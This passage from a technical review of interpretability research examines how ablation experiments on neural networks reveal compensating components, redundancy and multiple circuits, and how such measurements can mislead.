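For example, one neuron in Gemma suppresses or promotes words like "wrong". Its fitted line has an own_r of about −0.22 and a slope of −0.73, so its contribution is −0.95 in the intact model, −0.22 when the core is neutral and +0.51 when the core is reversed. With the core reversed, the neuron looks like a backup that has switched on to support the original verdict. On the counterweight account, it is pushing against the core as it always does, and the core now points the other way.

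A component that switched on only when the core's signal fell below some level would stay flat and then rise. Most of the directions showed no such step. The slope was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81 directions (52 counterweights and 16 relays), which shows that they respond to the core but not that the response is a straight line. To test the shape, Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line at λ = 1, 0 and −1, then ran the models at λ = ½ and −½. The lines predicted the new measurements with a median error of 9% of each direction's range and an R² between 0.65 and 0.91, depending on the model (1 is a perfect fit).

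These are interpolations, and other methods were more accurate. Joining neighbouring measurements with straight segments gave about a quarter of the line's squared error, and a quadratic curve gave about a sixth. The lines also needed separate intercepts for true and false statements. With one intercept for both, the predictions for Mistral were worse than using each direction's own average. In the experiment, the responses were gradual and nearly straight over this range, which counts against a sharp switch there. Beyond λ = −1, most responses level off.

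Some evidence for a standing connection doesn't depend on the shape of the curve. Directions that read from the residual stream in the same way that the core writes to it tended to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. Ahmad and colleagues calculated this alignment from the weights alone. But the alignment doesn't predict whether a direction helps or opposes, and it correlates about as well with the direction's effect in the intact model as with the slope. The featured counterweights also responded in the same way in the models before instruction tuning.

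### Uncontrolled doses and LayerNorm

If the response depends on λ, standard ablations are hard to compare because each gives a different λ. Zero ablation is neutral only if zero lies halfway between the core's values on the two statements. Mean ablation is neutral on average, but on some pairs it gave a λ above 5 or below −5. Resampled ablation from a balanced set of statements is roughly a random choice between λ = 1, which changes nothing, and λ = −1, which reverses the signal. Some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda observed could come from this variation in λ, though nobody has measured how much.

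Ahmad and colleagues also estimate that LayerNorm explains at most 4.5% of the compensation they examined, far below Rushing and Nanda's 30%. The two figures don't conflict, because the lower one comes from three selected counterweights in three models and from an intervention that swaps the core's value instead of deleting it. Deleting an important component usually shrinks the residual stream, while swapping its value doesn't necessarily do so. The 4.5% came from settings well beyond λ = −1, and at λ = −1 the share was never above 0.6%. LayerNorm also can't turn a direction that opposes the verdict into one that supports it, because it only multiplies every contribution by the same positive number.

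### Counterweights that help

A backup can also produce a straight line, so a straight line is weaker evidence against backups than it seems. In the backup gate from an earlier section, A₂ = X × (1 − A₁), so A₂ rises in exact proportion as we reduce A₁. It would pass the test for a counterweight perfectly, even though it never opposes anything. The backup name movers in GPT-2 also responded gradually when Gong and colleagues weakened the name movers.

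The sign of the slope shows only whether a component contributes more as the core weakens, so to tell a brake from a backup we also need to know the component's contribution in the intact model. By that standard, some of the counterweights are backups. One neuron in layer 24 of Mistral has a fitted contribution of 0.002 in the intact model, 0.095 when the core is neutral and 0.188 when it is reversed. The neuron does almost nothing until the core weakens, and then it supports the verdict. Four of Mistral's eleven counterweights have a positive fitted contribution in the intact model.

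The same problem affects the test on GPT-2 Small, where Ahmad and colleagues used two of the name movers, L9H6 and L9H9, as the core. Of the ten later heads in the circuit, seven followed the law, all as counterweights. Two others had slopes too small to distinguish from zero. The last, L11H10, had a curved response that became nearly straight when the researchers set L10H7 along with the core, which suggests that L11H10 responds to the name movers mainly through L10H7.

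For six of the seven heads, the last section gave the effect Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured when they ablated that head alone. A positive number means the head supports the right name in the intact model.

| Head | Role | Slope | Effect of ablating it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −0.886 | −1.249 |
| L11H2 | Backup | −0.127 | −0.359 |
| L10H2 | Backup | −0.084 | 0.052 |
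| L10H0 | Name mover | −0.055 | 0.378 |
| L11H9 | Backup | −0.018 | 0.045 |
| L10H10 | Backup | −0.018 | 0.113 |

Only L10H7 and L11H2 oppose the right name. L10H7 has by far the steepest slope, so much of the compensation on this task does come from a head that opposes the right name. But four of the other heads help the model choose the right name, and one of them is a name mover. The two experiments used different altered prompts, so their numbers are only roughly comparable. Still, describing all seven heads as opposing the name movers is misleading.

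Joint ablation supports the same conclusion. In Gong and colleagues' experiment, ablating the backups after the name movers lowered the logit difference by a further 1.02. That drop would have been small if the backups had merely worked against the correct answer.

Ahmad and colleagues list other limits. They tested the four larger models on one task and read the answer at a single token. They chose directions that each promote or suppress words about truth and falsity, so the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays can't be extended to networks in general. They also accept that their results don't rule out a component that is unconnected to the core in the intact model and becomes active only after an ablation. The study gives good evidence that brakes are common and that researchers have mistaken some of them for backups, but it doesn't show that backups don't exist.

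### States the network never reaches

A more general objection to every experiment in this section is that an ablation can give a network a combination of activations that no input would produce. Training never prepared the network for such a combination, so its response may reveal little about how it normally works. Rushing and Nanda raise this worry about their own results. They first assumed that the models had learned to repair themselves, but LayerNorm's effect looked like a side effect of the arithmetic, and they suspect that other instances of self-repair will too.

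Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how easily such states arise. Suppose two activations naturally stay within a circle of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) lie on its edge. Patching the second value of (0, 1) into (1, 0) gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the centre and therefore outside the circle, even though each value is natural on its own. Grant and colleagues prove that patching only some activations can produce unnatural states unless the natural region is a box aligned with the axes. They also found that three commonly used methods produced states outside the normal range.

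Some of these states are harmless. If later layers ignore the respect in which a state is unusual, the rest of the computation is the same as it would have been. Others activate what Grant and colleagues call *hidden pathways*, which are parts of the network that normal inputs leave inactive. They illustrate this with a small network that has four inputs and three hidden units, each of which outputs 0 when its total input is negative:

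- u₁ = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)
- u₂ = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)
- u₃ = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network chooses class A if u₁ + u₂ + u₃ is above 0, and class B otherwise. To turn B into A, a researcher adds the average difference between the two classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

| State | h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄ | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
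| Natural A | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| Natural B | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Natural B | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| First B, altered | 0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Second B, altered | 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

The intervention succeeds both times. But in the first altered state, the answer changes only because of u₃, which no natural input activates. A researcher who looked only at the output would think the intervention had confirmed how the network normally recognises class A.

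A backup that became active only in unnatural states would be a hidden pathway of this kind. Grant and colleagues stress that whether this matters depends on the claim. If we want to know what a model will do after someone removes a head, a hidden pathway that restores the answer is part of the result, because the unnatural state is the one we are studying. But it could mislead us about whether the model had a second way to reach the answer on a normal input.

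Realistic replacement values help but don't guarantee a realistic overall state. McGrath and colleagues used values from other prompts in the same dataset to keep them realistic. Ahmad and colleagues restricted their fits to λ between −1 and 1, which keeps the core within its natural range. In both cases the rest of the network still carries information about the original text, so the combination can be as unnatural as the point (1, 1).

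Researchers can check how much an intervention changed the network's activations. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that interventions on the model Gemma 3 left the size of the residual stream between 0.91 and 1.10 times its original value, about the same as the ordinary variation between prompts. This check would detect the shrinkage that LayerNorm amplifies, but it could miss a small change that activates one normally inactive unit.

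Grant and colleagues also tried to prevent the problem by adding a penalty to one patching method. The penalty keeps altered states close to natural ones, and it reduced the divergence in a 7-billion-parameter model without making the method less accurate. But they have no general way to tell harmful divergence from harmless divergence, and their penalty reduces both. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) addresses this gap with test cases in which the harmful interventions are known, so researchers can score methods for detecting them.

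Another kind of control tests whether a network compensates for any disturbance of a given size. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) compares ablating a block of an image model with making changes of the same size at the same place that are unrelated to what the block computed. The compensation depended on the block's content, not on the size of the disturbance. The matched wrong groups in Gong and colleagues' experiment served the same purpose for GPT-2. These controls are evidence against a generic reaction to damage, though a hidden pathway could also depend on content.

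The best answer to the objection is behaviour observed without ablation. L10H7 suppresses copying on ordinary text, so this role can't be an artefact of the experiments that revealed it. Rushing and Nanda also observed backup name movers copying names when they ran GPT-2 Small on a wider range of text. The backups can therefore copy names in states the model reaches without ablation, but this doesn't show whether they would take over on the prompts where the name movers normally do the copying.

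## Components that matter only when removed together

Two ordinary lamps in one room don't respond to each other, whereas a backup or a brake changes its output when we ablate another component. A clear case of lamp-like overdetermination in a trained network would have to meet three conditions: ablating either component alone has little effect, ablating both has a large effect, and each component's output stays the same when we ablate the other. Without the third condition, the pair could be a component and its backup.

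### Small transformers that sort numbers

The widest reported gap between single and joint ablation comes from very small models. In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, Ye (2026) trained ten transformers to sort lists of 3 to 7 integers, then tested them on lists of 8 to 11. Each model has four layers, each with four attention heads and an MLP, for a total of 20 components. Ye ranked the components by gradient (how sensitive the model's error is to their weights) and by how much ablating them reduced accuracy. Ye called a component a "Gradient Bloat" if it ranked at least six places higher by gradient than by ablation.

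Ablating a single Bloat lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while ablating a model's Bloats together lowered it by 43.8. The joint effect should be compared with the sum of the single effects, because ablating several components would do several times the average damage even if their effects simply added. Ye describes the joint damage as 14 times what would be expected from the individual results, but 14 is the ratio of the joint effect to the average single effect.

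The paper doesn't state how many components each joint ablation included. It counts 35 Bloats among the attention heads of the ten models, an average of 3.5 per model. The effects of removing these heads one at a time would add up to about 11 points per model, so the joint effect is roughly four times the sum. Even if all four MLPs in every model were also Bloats, the sum would be only about 23 points. The joint effect is therefore larger than the sum on average, but by much less than a factor of 14.

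The average also hides large differences between models. Four of the ten show the range:

| Model | Accuracy before ablation | Average drop, one Bloat | Drop, all Bloats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 42 | 78% | 9.0 | 14 |
| Seed 456 | 65% | 9.5 | 41 |
| Seed 6060 | 72% | 2.7 | 72 |
| Seed 4040 | 73% | −0.5 | 73 |

With seed 42, the joint effect is smaller than the sum of the single effects, which would already be 18 with only two Bloats. The result with seed 4040 is very close to what an OR gate would do, since ablating one Bloat slightly improved accuracy on average and ablating all of them reduced it to zero.

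It is less clear that the Bloats were all doing the same work at once. Ye says that they compensate for one another, as backups do, but did not measure whether the remaining Bloats changed their output. The heads' positions are slight evidence that they were working at once. Of the 35 heads, 21 are in the same layer of their respective models, and heads in one layer run in parallel, so they can't respond to each other's ablation within a single run. A later component could still compensate for one missing head but not for two. The effects of removing single Bloats are probably also underestimates, because a small single effect was one of the criteria for counting a component as a Bloat.

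The choice of measure can also hide a component's effect. Ye counted a list as correct only if every number was in the right place. Suppose the right number has a logit 3 higher than its nearest rival. Two heads contribute 2 each to this lead, and the rest of the network contributes −1. Without either one of the heads the lead is still 1, but without both the rival leads by 1. Either head is enough for the right answer, so the answer is overdetermined, even though the heads' contributions to the lead simply add. A researcher who removed one head at a time would see no change in accuracy, but would see the lead fall by 2 each time.

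### Two opposite meanings of redundancy

*Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (Kendiukhov, 2026) reports the opposite result in Geneformer, a transformer trained on the activity of genes in single cells. Kendiukhov ablated features in pairs and triples and measured the effect on features in a later layer. The joint effect was 0.74 of the sum of the single effects for pairs, and 0.59 for triples from the same biological pathway. Among 5,000 measurements on triples, the joint effect was smaller than the sum in 94.1% and larger in 0.14%. Kendiukhov uses the same term, redundancy, for this result and infers that the model has no gates that need several of these features at once.

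The gates from the earlier section show why this inference fails. Each starts from the state where both inputs are on (for removal) or both are off (for addition):

| Gate | Remove one at a time, summed | Remove both | Add one at a time, summed | Add both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| AND | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Adder | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A joint effect smaller than the sum of the individual effects is a sign of redundancy when we add inputs, because the second input has little left to contribute, but when we remove inputs it is a sign that each needed the other. Removing one input of an AND gate destroys the output, so removing the second does no further damage. The ratio of joint effect to sum is then 1/2 for two inputs and 1/3 for three. Kendiukhov's ratios of 0.74 and 0.59 fall between those values and the adder's ratio of 1, so they don't rule out gates that need several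 features. They do count against OR gates among the features tested.

"Redundant" can therefore mean that components can replace one another, or that the damage from removing them overlaps. Only components that can replace one another are hard to find by ablating one at a time. Geneformer's features were not hard to find this way. Kendiukhov ablated 4,065 features of one layer individually, and all but 8 had at least one sizeable effect on a later feature.

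Overlapping damage doesn't prove that an AND gate exists either. Activations of such features usually can't go below zero, so if one ablation has already switched off a later feature, another can't reduce it further. The evidence also doesn't suggest that features duplicate each other because they belong to one pathway, since the only triple drawn from two different pathways had a ratio of 0.56, slightly lower than the average for triples from the same pathway.

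Kendiukhov also concludes that redundancy deepens as more features are ablated, because the ratio falls from 0.74 for pairs to 0.59 for triples. The overlaps between pairs are enough to explain this drop. If each single effect is 1, a pair with a ratio of 0.74 has a joint effect of 1.48, so its members overlap by 0.52. A triple contains three pairs, and subtracting three such overlaps from 3 leaves 1.44, a ratio of 0.48. The measured ratio is higher, so the triples overlap less than expected from the pairs alone.

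### The sign can depend on the scale

For components that are only partly replaceable, even the sign of the comparison can depend on how we measure the effect. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, give an example from a small language model that has to close an angle bracket. The model gives ">" a probability of 0.547. Ablating one of two small parts of its weights lowers this to 0.158, ablating the other lowers it to 0.243, and ablating both lowers it to 0.046. The same four probabilities give three different answers:

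| Size of the drop in | First part | Second part | Sum | Both parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.389 | 0.304 | 0.693 | 0.501 |
| Log-odds | 1.862 | 1.325 | 3.187 | 3.221 |
| Log-probability | 1.242 | 0.811 | 2.053 | 2.476 |

In probabilities, the joint effect is clearly smaller than the sum of the two single effects, and it has to be, because the single drops add up to more than the 0.547 that could be lost. In log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), the joint effect almost exactly equals the sum. In log-probabilities, it is larger than the sum, as in an OR gate.

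This problem doesn't arise with a perfect OR gate, where neither ablation alone changes the probability but both together lower it, so the joint effect exceeds the sum of the single effects on all of these scales. The safest evidence of overdetermination is therefore that both single effects are close to zero on a scale that, unlike accuracy, registers small changes.

### A model of the fly's visual system

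Measuring each component's individual effect also doesn't tell us which components are enough for a behaviour. Dhawan (2026) tested this in *FlyHack* on flyvis, a network whose wiring follows a map of the fruit fly's visual system. It has 604 adjustable connections, each representing all the links from one cell type to another. The network takes moving patterns as input and estimates their direction and speed.

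In ten trained versions of the network, Dhawan removed each connection in turn and measured the effect. He then kept only the connections with the largest effects and set the others to zero. The reduced network passed if, on at least six of eight clips, its direction was within 45° of the full network's and its response was between half and twice the size. It needed a median of 320 connections to pass. A greedy search that added one connection at a time found no passing set of 60 or fewer connections in any version.

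Replacing the missing connections with averages appeared to work far better, because the averages came from the same clip the network was processing and so carried information about which way the pattern was moving. The search found a passing set in 16 of 20 cases, with a median of 4.5 connections, but only 3 of those sets contained any path from the light-sensing cells to the output.

Many OR gates in the network would explain the failure under zero ablation, because ranking connections by the effect of removing each one alone puts both inputs of an OR gate near the bottom. But the failure would also occur if the behaviour needed hundreds of connections that each contribute a little. A greedy search can also stall when connections help only in combination, because no single addition improves the score.

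That last problem did occur in another of Dhawan's experiments, which asked whether the cells that detect motion kept their preferred directions. Starting from a core of 184 connections, a search that added one connection at a time failed in all ten versions, even after 60 additions. A search that added a whole cell type at a time, with all its outgoing connections, succeeded in six. Dhawan then pruned those six sets until no single added connection could go, which left between 13 and 31. So small sets existed, and the connection-by-connection search had missed them. (They met a lenient standard. When he also required responses of roughly normal strength, only two of the six unpruned sets still passed.)

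### Searching for the most damaging combination

We can also start from the parts that seem unimportant and ask whether the network can do without *any* combination of them. Bushnaq and colleagues turned this requirement into a method called adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD. It divides up a network's weights instead of its heads or neurons:

1. Write each weight matrix as a sum of simple *subcomponents* plus a small remainder. Each subcomponent reads one pattern from the activations and writes one pattern in response.
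2. Train a second network to assign each subcomponent an importance g, between 0 and 1, at every token.
3. Multiply each subcomponent by m = g + (1 − g) × r, where r can be anything from 0 to 1. If g is 1, the subcomponent stays intact. If g is 0, r decides how much of it remains.
4. In some runs, choose the values of r at random. In others, adjust them step by step to move the output as far as possible from the original network's.
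5. Train the subcomponents and their importances so that the output stays the same in both kinds of run, with a penalty for every subcomponent marked important.

An ordinary test of a circuit removes everything outside it at once and tries no other combination, so it can miss parts whose effects cancel. Suppose an output is 2 + a − b, where a and b are both 1. Removing both leaves the output at 2, so both seem unimportant, but removing b alone raises it to 3, and removing a alone lowers it to 1. VPD would test these removals too, and would have to mark both parts as important.

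The requirement also helps with OR gates. VPD can't mark both inputs as unimportant, because step 4 would then remove them together and change the output. But it can mark A₁ as important and A₂ as unimportant, since A₁ will always be there to keep the output at 1, and the penalty in step 5 favours this over marking both as important. VPD therefore keeps at least one sufficient cause, but it can leave out all the others, as ACDC does.

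Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. The decomposition used about 10,000 subcomponents, and an average of 205 were important at any one token. The original model's prediction error (its cross-entropy loss) was 2.71. It rose to 2.84 when the unimportant subcomponents were weakened at random, and to 2.94 when all of them were removed. These increases are larger than they look, because the original model had reached a loss of 2.84 after 27% of its training and 2.94 after only 12%.

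Combinations chosen to be harmful did much more damage. The next table shows how much they changed the model's output probabilities, measured by KL divergence, which is 0 when nothing changes. More search steps give the method more chances to find a damaging combination.

| Search steps | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.26 |
| 320 | 40.22 |

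Removing some combinations of supposedly unimportant parts changes the output drastically. Random testing gave little sign of this, so a researcher who removes a few random combinations can't assume that removing the others would be harmless.

Bushnaq and colleagues argue that we shouldn't expect complete robustness. A network can store more mechanisms than it has neurons, but each inactive mechanism then adds a little noise. Suppose 10,000 inactive parts each add 0.01 or −0.01 at random. Their total is typically around 1 in either direction. But if we remove exactly the parts that add −0.01, the other 5,000 or so add up to about 50, which ruins the output even though no part was doing anything useful. The search has to use the same values of r for a whole batch of texts to make such combinations harder to find, since noise that lines up on one text will usually not line up on others.

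This defence is reasonable, but it sets no clear standard for how much damage is acceptable. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest considering which ablations someone might realistically perform, and say that their decomposition is less robust than they would like. The search climbs step by step from a starting point, so it can miss the worst combination, and even a good score would not guarantee robustness.

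The method takes a lot of compute for such a small model. Each step of the search for harmful combinations requires another pass through the network. Based on the dimensions that Bushnaq and colleagues give, the second network, which assigns the importances, has roughly 540 million parameters, about eight times as many as the model under analysis. They say they need a more efficient method, among other things, before they can decompose larger models.

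### Why training produces redundancy

Nobody designs redundancy into these networks, so it must come from training. Wang and colleagues suggest dropout as the cause in GPT-2, and dropout does favor true duplicates. If training switches off each component 10% of the time, a task that relies on one component fails 10% of the time, while a task with two components that are each sufficient fails only 1% of the time.

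Dropout can't be necessary for recovery, however, since Chinchilla was trained without it and still recovered from ablations. Dropout could still have an effect in networks that use it. The evidence from Chinchilla is also limited because much of its recovery came from MLPs suppressing the answer less, rather than from duplication.

Ordinary gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights to reduce its error, may be enough. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites Rohweder, Dutta and Gurevych (2026), among others, for the view that models carry out the same function through redundant pathways, though its own experiments don't settle whether the pathways are independent. A minimal example shows how gradient descent can divide up a task. Suppose two weights receive the same input x, and the output is

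(w₁ + w₂) × x.

The error depends only on the sum of the two weights, so its gradient is the same for both, and every training step changes them by the same amount. If they start at 0.3 and 0.1 and the task requires a sum of 1, they end at 0.6 and 0.4, so both contribute to the result.

Weight decay, a common addition to training that penalises the squares of the weights, also favours redundancy. One weight of 1 has a penalty of 1, two weights of 0.5 have a total penalty of 0.5, and ten weights of 0.1 have a total penalty of 0.1. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) found evidence of this effect in image classifiers. Groups of neurons that carried the same information, called clones in the paper, appeared in networks trained with weight decay but not in otherwise similar networks trained without it. According to the paper, clones are unlikely in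 most networks trained on ImageNet, a larger and harder set of images, so weight decay alone is not enough to produce them.

Two components that share a task overdetermine the answer only if each is enough to produce it alone. In the two-weight example, removing either weight lowers the output, so single ablation finds both. The answer becomes overdetermined if the network learns to give the right token a larger lead in the logits than is needed to rank it first. Language models are trained to give the right token a high probability, so increasing its lead lowers the loss even when it already ranks first. With two candidate tokens, a lead of 2 gives a loss of 0.127, and a lead of 4 gives a loss of 0.018. Adding a second component that contributes 2 therefore lowers the loss, although the first was enough for the right answer. Ablating either one then leaves the answer unchanged but halves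 the lead.

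## Several circuits that each reproduce the behaviour

If a network has two ways of doing a task, a circuit that contains only one of them can reproduce the behaviour. A search that favours small circuits will leave out the other, just as it keeps only one branch of an OR gate. Calling the result "the circuit" for a task therefore implies both that this circuit is enough and that no other circuit is. The usual tests check only whether it is enough.

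### Counting every circuit in a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether only one circuit in a network reproduces its behaviour, using networks small enough to try every circuit. Their main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. They then listed every possible circuit and ran each one with the rest of the network deleted. 85 circuits made no errors.

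Each circuit also had many possible interpretations. An interpretation assigns a logic gate to each neuron so that the gate's values match the neuron's activations. The 85 circuits had 45,543 interpretations in total, an average of about 536 each.

They also worked in the other direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR:

- (A or B) and not (A and B)
- (A and not B) or (B and not A)

For each algorithm, they looked for groups of neurons that could represent its intermediate steps. To test a match, they replaced the value of a step in the algorithm with its value on another input, did the same to the matching neurons in the network, and compared the outputs. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm, so the test could not establish which algorithm the network used or which neurons carried it out.

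The 85 circuits are not 85 independent causes, because a circuit that works with or without some connection counts twice. One circuit with six optional connections could count as 64. The NESS test and the Halpern-Pearl definition exclude unnecessary parts from a cause, but this count includes circuits that contain them. Still, Méloux and colleagues report that choosing the simplest explanation left more than one.

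As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but adding gates beyond about four did not reduce it further. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

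### Two circuits for the name task

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for multiple circuits in GPT-2 for choosing between "Mary" and "John". They found one circuit, then searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections.

| | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|
| Connections | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Accuracy of the circuit alone | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the model without the circuit | 46.2% | 45.8% |

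The circuits share only 96 connections, about twice the roughly 46 expected by chance. Chen, Jin and colleagues conclude that a model can have several separate mechanisms for one task and that, unlike backups, these mechanisms are all active in normal operation.

The last row of the table casts doubt on that conclusion. If A and B were independent, B would still produce the right answer after A is removed, just as the second lamp still lights the room. Removing A leaves 1,193 of B's connections in place, yet accuracy falls to about the level of guessing. Either B needs some of the connections it shares with A, or other connections left in the model interfere with it.

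Twenty searches with the penalty produced circuits with an average accuracy of 99.6%. Only 11 connections appeared in every circuit, which Chen, Jin and colleagues take as evidence against a common core. But those 11 alone achieved over 90% accuracy, which suggests that the circuits share a very small core.

Three of the 11 connections achieved 86.7% by themselves. They form a chain from the input through the first MLP and L10H7 to the output. L10H7 is the negative name mover that lowers the score of "Mary" in the intact model. The three-connection circuit cuts off the inputs that determine where L10H7 attends, so the head probably attends about equally to every word. It would then lower the score of "John", which appears twice, more than that of "Mary", which appears once. If so, the circuit gets the right answer from a head that normally lowers that answer's score. A circuit that is sufficient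 in isolation need not be an actual cause of the intact model's answer.

### Two causes or two descriptions of one cause

Two circuits can differ in many connections and still describe one mechanism, as two routes through a city can use different streets but cross the same bridge. Removing the circuits separately and together helps to tell these cases apart:

| Intervention | Two independent circuits | Two descriptions of one mechanism |
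|---|---|---|
| Remove circuit 1 | Behaviour survives | Behaviour fails |
| Remove circuit 2 | Behaviour survives | Behaviour fails |
| Remove both | Behaviour fails | Behaviour fails |

The two GPT-2 circuits fit the right-hand column, but this is not conclusive. The heads that remain after an ablation can push the model towards the wrong name, as they did in Vaidyanathan and colleagues' experiment, and so hide a second circuit that still works.

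*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* addresses the same question for circuits found from different inputs. The models had to copy from earlier in the text, predicting D after A B C D … A B C. The researchers made four sets of inputs using words from different frequency bands, from rare to very common, plus a control set that followed the words' natural frequencies. They ran ACDC three times on each set in five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

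Circuits from different bands differed. Depending on the model, two such circuits shared between 37% and 76% of the connections found in either. But repeated searches within one band, using new samples of words, gave circuits that differed almost as much, sharing between 38% and 80%. In the four larger models, rare words also gave larger circuits than common words did.

The researchers then tested whether these differences affected what the circuits did:

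- **Unique connections.** They started with the connections common to all five sets and added those found only for one band. This improved accuracy on the other sets by 81–97% as much as on that band.
- **Common connections.** Connections found in at least three of the five sets were enough to recover nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy in every model except the smallest.
- **Swapped activations.** They replaced the residual stream at the last word with its value from a prompt in another band. In the four larger models, the output then matched the other prompt's answer at least 94% of the time, about as often as when both prompts came from the same band.

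These tests could have missed a real difference, so the researchers also trained small transformers on two rules. A cue at the start of each prompt determined whether the model should copy from the prompt or answer from a memorised table. Ablations confirmed that six of the transformers used attention heads for copying and MLPs for the table. In those six, circuits for different rules shared only 21% of their connections, and the connections unique to one rule did not help with the other. The tests can therefore detect two mechanisms, at least when the mechanisms are this distinct.

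The researchers found no reliable evidence that the Pythia models use different mechanisms for rare and common words. The results of removing circuits support this. When they removed any one of the 75 circuits and left the rest of the model in place, accuracy fell to 0.44% or less. If there were a second, independent circuit, it should have kept the answers correct, unless the removal also disrupted it.

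ACDC keeps or deletes a connection at all word positions at once, so it could miss two bands that use the same connection at different positions. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* concludes that unstable searches and interchangeable connections both contribute to the variety of circuits. It leaves open whether the models also contain independent pathways. Testing for those would require ablating several circuits together.

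### Removing the circuit and searching again

A more direct way to look for a second circuit is to delete the first and repeat the search. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle, 2026) did this for animacy, the distinction between living and non-living things. A model should favour a noun for a person, such as "engineer", after "The bridge was inspected by the", and a noun for a thing, such as "storm", after "The bridge was flooded by the". Punzo and colleagues compared the average logit of several hundred nouns for people with that of a similar number of nouns for things.

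They found each circuit with EAP-IG, a version of EAP that averages the gradient between a connection's altered and original values. They ranked the connections by score, then patched the highest-scoring ones from the "inspected" prompt into a run on the "flooded" prompt. *Faithfulness* is the fraction of the difference in the model's output between the two prompts that this patching restores. For each model, they chose the smallest tested circuit with a faithfulness of at least 0.85.

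They then removed that circuit and searched the remaining connections. In a separate test, they removed only its 20 highest-ranked connections before searching again.

| Model | Connections in the circuit | Circuit's faithfulness | Best after removing the circuit | Best after removing the top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 1,342 | 0.862 | 0.0004 | 0.024 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 16,806 | 0.921 | 0.0002 | 0.033 |
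| Gemma 3 4B | 4,992 | 0.879 | 0.00007 | 0.056 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 12,017 | 0.856 | 0.00003 | 0.016 |

The second search recovered almost nothing in any model. If there were a compact second circuit that used none of the deleted connections, it should have restored much of the difference, and its connections should have ranked highly once the original ones were gone. Another experiment, which didn't rely on a second search, supports this result. When Punzo and colleagues ablated only the top 20 connections, faithfulness fell below 0.06 in every model, while no other group of 20 that they tested lowered it below 0.58. If a backup could have taken over when the top 20 were ablated, faithfulness should have stayed higher.

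This is good evidence against a separate, compact circuit for this task, but it doesn't rule out redundancy. The connection from the input to the first MLP is among the most important in these models. If two later pathways depend on it, removing it disables both.

The original circuit may also have contained both sufficient pathways. EAP-IG averages the gradient, which gives credit to both inputs of an OR gate, and these circuits have thousands of connections. If the circuit did contain both pathways, deleting it removed both, so the second search could not find either.

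EAP-IG can also miss dormant backups. If a backup is off for both prompts, its outgoing connections have the same values in both runs, so they score 0. Removing the original circuit helps only if the new search computes activations with the circuit disabled, so that the backup can turn on.

A backup could also be hard to find if it is spread across thousands of connections that each contribute a little. Their scores may be too low to rank reliably, and no small group of them will restore the behaviour. Punzo and colleagues acknowledge that a backup might need a much larger set of connections, a different measure of success or different data.

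A search for accurate circuits without particular connections may fail even if those connections are not indispensable, because no single small circuit handles every kind of prompt in the dataset. In the GPT-2 name task, when Chen, Jin and colleagues removed the three-connection chain through L10H7 from the circuits they had already found, average accuracy fell to 52.3%. When they barred a new search from using the chain, it found no circuit with an accuracy above 80%. But when they ran separate searches on prompts with the names in each order, they found accurate circuits without the chain.

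The animacy circuits also failed on at least one other version of the task. On differently worded prompts that called for names instead of common nouns, GPT-2's original circuit was right 5% of the time, compared with 86% for the full model. Punzo and colleagues therefore say they found a robust circuit, but not *the* circuit for animacy.

### Accept, choose or report them all

Méloux and colleagues discuss accepting several explanations if each is useful for prediction or control. They compare this to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe the same motion in different terms. The comparison holds when two circuits predict the same results under every intervention we care about, but not when one implies that ablating a head will destroy the behaviour and the other implies that it won't. Researchers who plan to edit the model need to know which prediction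 is right.

Another option is to add criteria for choosing among the circuits. One is to prefer the smallest circuit, but Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation. They see more promise in requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states and to justify whatever it excludes. Wang and colleagues' completeness criterion has a similar aim, since it compares the circuit with the model after further ablations. These requirements can reveal a missing branch, but they make explanations larger and harder to test. Méloux and colleagues also suggest using several kinds of evidence instead of one score, and say there may be no unique explanation.

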